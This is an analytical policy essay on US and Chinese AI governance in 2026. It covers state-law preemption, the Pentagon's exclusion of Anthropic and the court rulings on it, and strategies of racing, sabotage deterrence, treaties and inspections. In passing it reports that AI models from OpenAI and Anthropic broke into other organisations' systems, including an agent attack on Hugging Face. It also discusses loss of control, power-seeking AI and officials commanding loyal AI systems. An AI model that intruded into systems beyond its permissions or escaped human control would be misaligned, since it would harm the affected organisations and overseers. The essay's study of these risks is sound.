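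States were still legislating six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported. Some of the strongest resistance came from Republicans. Florida became the first state to bring a civil lawsuit against OpenAI, and in September its attorney general asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. That month, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). On 14 October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Most of these officials were worried about children and consumers, and they went ahead despite the race with China.

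Congress has moved towards the states' position. A bipartisan draft in June would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It covered only the developers of the largest models and blocked new state duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed making it a "floor", so that states could keep any rule that protected people better than the federal one.

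The attempt to impose a single national standard through the executive branch, after the Senate had refused almost unanimously, was worrying. A national standard would not in itself weaken democracy, since Congress often replaces state rules with federal ones and voters can punish it for doing so. So far, the states have spent time and money on legal disputes over the attempt, and Colorado may have lost part of a law as a result.

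### An accord without a law

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI in general. The companies promised to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop them from hacking into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are a more obvious cause of these promises than competition with China. Signing was voluntary, and the accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

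On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, explicitly citing competition as a reason. It is to coordinate federal policy so that "America continues to lead the World". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The announcement did not specify the Force's powers or a timetable. Clayton has said it will study existing law and consider what Congress could do.

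The accord and the Force took no powers from Congress, which can still pass a law on the same subjects. But outsiders have little to challenge in court because the accord is voluntary. A company can also leave it without the approval of voters or legislators. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken promise as deception, as it does with false advertising. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would then judge companies while serving on a Force whose purpose is to keep them ahead of foreign competitors.

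Another member, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm, cited Chinese dominance as a reason to oppose AI safety rules. The Force also includes Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department who wrote the March memo that justified excluding Anthropic from military work.

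### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. Judge Rita Lin based it largely on facts that neither side disputed.

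In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but still barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance existing law had not anticipated. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do or switch off a model it had delivered.

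In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, as part of a strategy in which he argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to force it to supply Claude without limits. The threats were inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was indispensable to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

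The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Neither statement mentioned China. In a four-page memo written afterwards, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company might tamper with Claude during a war. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

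### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. The California case concerned a 2010 law that lets the department exclude a supplier if "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system. In August 2026 Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of an adversary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, and it based much of that distrust on the company's public criticism.

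Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before punishing it. No law allowed Hegseth to order a boycott by every military contractor. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to buy its AI from another supplier.

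A month later, on 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The case concerned a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenter, Judge Karen Henderson, had said at the hearing in May that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

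The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws, but the Washington court also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair procedure, which Lin had accepted. The government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could alter a government model after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This reasoning could apply to every major AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

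For now the Washington ruling stands, so the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not cover other federal agencies. On 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

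### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's side also makes a democratic argument. He said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But it thinks the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). This is a reasonable objection to letting a company run military policy. It justifies choosing another supplier, but not punishing a company for its opinions or telling unrelated businesses to boycott it.

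A contract is also a weak protection against mass surveillance, because a government that can choose among suppliers will tend to find one whose terms it likes. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department said that their agreement included safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo. A law passed by Congress would bind every supplier and the department.

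Anthropic was in an unusually strong position to fight back. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and several technology trade groups supported it in court, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small contractor that depended on the Pentagon might have accepted any terms, and the public might never have learned of the disagreement.

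Rivalry with China contributed at most indirectly, through Hegseth's demand for speed. An actual war had a clearer effect. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". If judges came to see a long technology race as they see a war, they might defer to the executive for decades.

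### What suspicion did to scientists

The best-measured harm from rivalry with China began before the current AI boom. MIT Technology Review's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021) examined the Justice Department's China Initiative cases. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Many cases against academics concerned paperwork about foreign ties rather than theft of secrets.

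The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, ran a quieter campaign from 2018, writing to universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign funding or jobs. Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science* in 2023 that 103 of 246 scientists under suspicion had lost their jobs, and that about four-fifths of the 246 were Asian. Some had broken the rules, for instance by running a second laboratory in China without disclosing it. But the NIH dealt with the universities, which wanted to protect their grants, so scientists could lose their careers without the trial that defendants in the China Initiative could demand.

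*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially after accounting for how influential the papers were. The comparison removes the effect of changes common to all international work, but the first group may also have suffered from visa problems, the trade war and China's own restrictions.

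*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that, between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and more of them went to other English-speaking countries. It also estimated that anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 per cent. The China Initiative started only in November 2018, so these figures describe the effect of worsening relations in general.

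*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, in which 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and thinking about leaving is a much smaller step than leaving. Even so, the three studies use different methods and their findings are broadly consistent.

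In September 2024, two years after the China Initiative ended, the House voted to revive it, but the Senate did not act. The rules that replaced it are less arbitrary. Applicants for federal research money must disclose foreign jobs and funding, and a 2022 law bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects. These rules apply regardless of ancestry, although officials still choose whom to investigate.

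### New laws and inquiries

California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025 despite the argument about China. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, about a week after Trump's order. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws. That ban could have blocked rules like the one in Illinois, even though a chatbot's suitability as a therapist has little to do with who leads in military technology.

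Federal institutions have also acted against companies that the White House regards as national champions. An FTC official confirmed in September 2026 that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened his own inquiry into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. An inquiry can force a company to explain its actions, but it changes nothing on its own. The FTC is also a less independent check than a court because the president can dismiss its members.

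The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, order them to withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These powers cover American companies that sell in Europe. But the EU also wants its companies to compete, and in July it postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028. Because elected governments and the European Parliament agreed to the delay, it harms safety more than democracy.

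### Party control in China

China has few checks on government power left for the same rivalry to weaken. The Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to direct research policy, as American export controls made self-reliance more urgent. Companies must allow party organisations to operate inside them, and public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values". The reported advice to AI leaders not to visit the United States also gives the state some control over their movements.

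Competition over AI may strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's control over technology companies, but it didn't create that control. The party stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares in 2020 and then fined Alibaba, before frontier AI had become a main subject of rivalry. Rivalry has also made the party more accommodating to business in some ways, because the state needed technology companies to grow. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including the founder of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Jack Ma, who had been largely out of public view since the crackdown.

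The Anthropic dispute shows how much America still differs from China. The company refused a demand from the defence department, criticised the government in public, won a case against it, and could still sell its shares. No Chinese company could expect an independent court to overrule the armed forces. This difference is one of the main reasons to want a democracy to win the contest, and a government that punishes such refusals narrows it.

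### Rivalry and Trump's wider aims

| Event | Did officials cite foreign rivalry? | Other likely causes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to override state AI laws | Yes | Cost of complying with many laws, and dislike of regulation | No federal law or court ruling, and many states still legislating |
| White House Accord | Not as the main reason | Break-ins by the companies' models | Voluntary promises |
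| Super Intelligence Force | Yes | Public concern about AI | No stated powers |
| Exclusion of Anthropic | Not in the two directives | Contract terms and the company's criticism | One designation unlawful, the other in force |
| Investigations of scientists | Yes | Real breaches of disclosure rules, and ethnic suspicion | China Initiative over, disclosure rules still in force |

Officials made the least effort to cite rivalry with China as a justification for the most serious abuse on this list, the retaliation against Anthropic that Lin found. That retaliation resembles the Trump administration's treatment of critics with no connection to AI. In 2025 Trump issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents, and his administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard University's research grants. District judges ruled against the government in those cases too. An administration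 willing to do this would probably have clashed with an outspoken AI company even if China had no AI industry.

The contest may still have raised the stakes. Hegseth wanted unrestricted access to Claude because he thought AI would decide future wars, and the government argued that courts should defer to it because the technology was so vital. Something similar happened with state laws. Many of Trump's allies already opposed regulation, and competition with China gave them an argument that also appealed to people who didn't. The argument failed to persuade the Senate or most states, but it served as a public justification for an order meant to bypass both.

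## Strategies for competing, deterring or agreeing to slow down

American officials used competition with China to justify overriding state AI laws, but staying ahead of China is also a strategy with serious supporters. Others would rather deter rivals from pursuing superintelligence by threatening to disable their projects, or negotiate an agreement to slow down. Governments could combine any of these strategies with stronger checks on power at home. A strategy that prevents unsafe development could still leave a few people with unchecked power, so each should be judged on both dangers.

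### Staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought the owners of superintelligence would "wield complete dominance". He feared that a dictatorship with such a system could last indefinitely, so he wanted the United States to build it first. He argued that a large lead would also help with safety, because the leader could spend extra months on alignment and still finish ahead. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

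Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, offered rivals more of an incentive to cooperate. It proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the technology's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", making permanent the advantage the West held when the Soviet Union fell. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he still wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

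CNAS adds that parity with China would itself be dangerous. It considers China's safety culture poor and its government unwilling to cooperate, so it expects two evenly matched countries to lower their safety standards in areas such as autonomous weapons and genetic engineering. It also thinks that spreading American AI abroad may do more for safety than limited diplomatic agreements. That depends on American AI being safer, which became harder to argue after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

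The claim that a lead improves safety fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can take more precautions when its rival is further behind. But a lead helps only if developers can use the extra time. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay by Amodei, he wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company that paused for six months would therefore fall behind its American competitors well before a Chinese one caught up. Using the national lead for safety work would require a rule or agreement binding all American developers. People who want the lead but oppose any such limit are giving up much of its safety benefit.

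A lead that promised a decisive advantage would also be hard to keep. Katzke and Futerman point out that if Chinese spies could steal the work, the lead would disappear, and if they couldn't, China might attack the project before it was finished. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race, but it would think so only if the race were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

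A smaller lead is less provocative. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in December 2026 that the United States insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific but was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Such a lead might limit China's influence over other countries without requiring a crash programme that concentrates power in America.

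### The triple-risk argument

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to defeat, war and loss of control over the AI. The United States could lose because at most one country can win, and a race it provoked could end in a Chinese victory.

A race makes war more likely because it speeds up military AI and leaves less time to think in a crisis. A state that was falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions. Fear of falling behind could also make it harder to contain a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

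A race weakens control of AI by taking time and money away from alignment research and making it harder for the two countries to do that research together. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and his co-authors cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Some people within the field therefore share the concern, although expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts of this kind.

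On this view, Aschenbrenner's plan depends on too many things going right. China would have to hold off attacking while America finished the system, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict with acceptable losses. The American government would also have to care about alignment after winning. Rendall and his co-authors see little sign that the Trump administration does.

A supporter of racing can reply that the danger of defeat is a reason to go faster. If the United States slows down alone, it becomes more likely to lose, and the evidence that China isn't racing comes from what China says and does in public. CNAS argued in 2025 that the race was already under way and that there was no better feasible alternative. However, it rated the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks "medium-low", higher than for any other subject it examined, which is a reason to try cooperating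 on them.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in *Racing toward clarity* that faster development of AGI could make relations between great powers more stable. Rendall and his co-authors accept that AI might reduce misunderstandings and help monitor arms agreements. But governments would have to trust the AI's advice, and they might reach the most dangerous stage of the race before they had good reason to trust it.

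Their proposals are fairly modest. They doubt that a ban on superintelligence could last, because better algorithms may eventually let people build it on widely available hardware. They would rather bring Chinese experts into international safety forums and share alignment research, since no country gains if its rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could share alignment methods in the same way while still competing in medicine, industry and most uses of AI. The triple-risk argument is therefore much stronger against a crash programme for superintelligence than against competition in general.

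### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence instead of a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, while Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder with China. The three expect rivals to sabotage any state that comes close to dominating the world through AI. The attacks might begin with covert interference in training, then escalate to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. If every government expected this, none would try to dominate the others. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

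The strategy appeals on safety grounds because a country has little reason to rush towards an advantage its rivals will not let it keep. Without a restraint like this, the three expect that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

Detection is a serious problem because a bid for superintelligence, unlike a nuclear attack, may look like an ordinary commercial project. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that spies identify 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. They would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so a government that attacked every flagged project would hit a harmless one about two-thirds of the time. Waiting for better evidence would reduce these mistakes, but the government might then act too late. The same problem arises whenever real bids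 are rare.

Sabotage might also fail, or push the work into hiding. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has found that Saddam Hussein then began a covert weapons programme with far more resources. A country that expected attacks on its data centres would have reason to scatter and hide them, which would make them harder for its own regulators and legislators to supervise.

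Escalation is the other main objection. Katzke and Futerman describe a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Real leaders have more at stake than players, but they have also taken extraordinary risks to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. A cyberattack might seem safer than a missile strike, so a government might be more willing to try one.

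*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, disputes the proposal. The proposal's supporters can answer that a threat need not be certain to discourage an expensive gamble, and that two governments could agree beforehand which projects would provoke a response. That answer is reasonable, but deterrence would then depend on much of the same inspection and trust as a treaty.

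Deterrence through threats of sabotage does little to protect democratic government. It could remove one reason for a secret national project to build superintelligence, but the sabotage would also be secret, and a president might have to order it within hours based on classified intelligence. Legislators would probably learn of the decision only after the other side had responded.

### An agreement to hold back

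Katzke and Futerman think an agreement not to build superintelligence could last because the situation is a trust dilemma. Whether it is one depends on how each government ranks four outcomes. These scores, which are only illustrative, fit their view:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 1 |

Racing alone scores less than mutual restraint because the winner still risks war, a loss of control and a coup at home. If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected scores are:

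Hold back: 4*r*

Race: 3*r* + 1(1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*

Holding back has the higher expected score if *r*, the probability that the rival also holds back, is above one half. The threshold was two-thirds in the earlier example, where mutual racing scored higher, at 2. An agreement therefore needs less trust when a race looks worse. Katzke and Futerman's own example scores mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0, which lowers the threshold to one ninth.

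But if racing alone scores 5 in the table, racing is worth 1 + 4*r*, which is always more than 4*r*. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which even a government that trusts its rival does better by racing. Much of the disagreement about a treaty therefore depends on whether a government would rather win alone or have nobody build superintelligence. A leader may prefer to win if they think engineers can control the system, or if they want more power at home, because what Katzke and Futerman count as harm to democracy could benefit that leader personally.

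Even a government that fears superintelligence might build it. In one example, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that puts national survival first would go ahead, despite the danger to everyone else. It would hold back if inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese system was below 10 per cent.

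### What inspectors would have to detect

Inspections can make an agreement work even if a country would prefer to win alone. Suppose a country scores 5 if it races alone, 4 if both sides hold back and 1 if both race. If the other side has a probability *d* of discovering a secret project early enough to start racing too, the expected score from cheating is 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*. This is less than 4 if *d* is above 25 per cent. If winning alone scored 20, *d* would have to exceed 84 per cent. Inspections can therefore be quite unreliable and still work if winning brings a modest advantage, but they have to be very good if it would let one country dominate the world.

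Inspectors would look for very large training runs. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) suggest that intelligence agencies watch energy use, construction and the movements of leading researchers. Outside auditors would check what the computers were doing, and mechanisms built into the chips could help them. An agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants might eventually take over some of this work.

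Governments often reject arms inspections because inspections reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue this is the main reason arms control is rare, since inspectors who can prove a country has no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack its permitted ones. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have found that agreements work best for military technologies that are easy to tell apart from civilian ones and not yet widely used in the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody yet depends on it. Keeping those data centres separate from the ones that run military AI would limit what inspectors saw.

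This is probably too optimistic. The companies that might build superintelligence already use their largest data centres to develop and run commercial products. An inspector might have to find out whether a company was using its newest model to serve customers or to design the next one, and both would happen on the same chips. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

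An agreement to slow down rather than stop would also need a measure of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published the improvement in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed using it to set the pace of development. Companies' results would be easy to compare if they used the same test text. But perplexity would miss improvements from later training, and outsiders would have to know that a company was reporting its best model.

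### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls them the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

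Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the meeting. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange they had planned for November.

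Bessent later said that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained what counts as a major military action or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. China's state news agency did quote Xi telling Trump that the countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

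These steps mostly address the danger of accidental war. A warning channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, and shared testing methods might make models somewhat safer. The talks do not limit how capable either country's AI may become. The steps also do little to protect democracy, because AI that a president used against domestic opponents would still be under human control.

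The American and Chinese armed forces are also talking more. The Korea Times reports that officials discussed crisis communications in Washington in early November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month. They were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the American government had slowed the talks. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in December.

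### A speed limit for American developers

A government can slow its own developers without a treaty, and Amodei has proposed a way to do it. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he still called the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 premature, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he thought the situation had since changed because AI systems were getting better at building their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

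*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for Congress to require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a broader way of pacing frontier development, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

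Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version with an exemption for safety work. It also postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the original pretraining date or the new one. The article still accepts that Anthropic made some change to its schedule, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

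Other evidence makes the slowdown look smaller. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as in 2025. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying "you can't do safety from second place", although he says Amodei has since accepted that a company can set a good example from second place.

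A legal speed limit would restrain American competitors but not Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if China never slowed down. The actual loss would be smaller, because people could continue the research with help from older models. Amodei's proposal is most convincing as a way to use part of a lead to give diplomats time to seek matching limits from China.

The limit could also help democracy by giving legislators time to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. But the limit would give a government agency great power over companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker. The Pentagon's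 retaliation against Anthropic makes this a serious worry, because an administration could keep extending the wait for a company that criticised it. Congress could reduce the danger by setting a maximum wait, publishing the tests a model must pass and letting companies appeal quickly to a court.

### Checks on companies and governments

Independent audits would address a weakness Amodei admits in Anthropic's long safety reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". But an auditor has to be able to report bad news without losing its income. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing, and Andersen failed to expose the fraud that brought Enron down. Congress responded by restricting such consulting and creating a board to inspect auditors. A similar board for AI auditors would also help a treaty, because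 a foreign government will not trust an auditor that a company can choose and dismiss.

Secret government programmes need a different kind of check. Congress could require the executive to tell it about any classified project to build or train frontier AI, and give the relevant committees their own cleared scientists. Congress had similar expertise from 1972 until 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. In 1988 the office warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence might fail catastrophically the first time the country needed it. A similar office could tell legislators whether an AI programme's safety tests were adequate without publishing the programme's methods, but legislators would still have to be willing to cut the programme's funding if the tests fell short.

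Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors and committees don't know to look for. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2025, would protect employees of AI companies who report dangers or lawbreaking. People in secret programmes need a separate route, because they can't lawfully go to a newspaper. Intelligence staff can already complain to Congress through an inspector general, but officials can hold up their complaints. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress an official's complaint that Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. The committees learned of the complaint because the inspector general told them it existed, and Trump later dismissed the inspector general. Complaints would be harder to block if a law let staff in AI programmes take them straight to cleared members of Congress from both parties.

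Rules about who may command government AI matter most for preventing a coup. A 2012 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own directives, and the requirement doesn't prevent one person from commanding a large automated force. A statute could forbid agencies to use systems that are loyal to a particular official, and require people in separate chains of command to approve any change to a military system's standing instructions. Courts and inspectors could have access to records of those instructions and of any orders the system refused. Such rules would slow some decisions, so they suit policing and the deployment of troops at home better than missile defence, where an operator may have only minutes. They would put the United States at little disadvantage in a race with China, because an army doesn't need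 to be able to arrest legislators to deter a foreign enemy.
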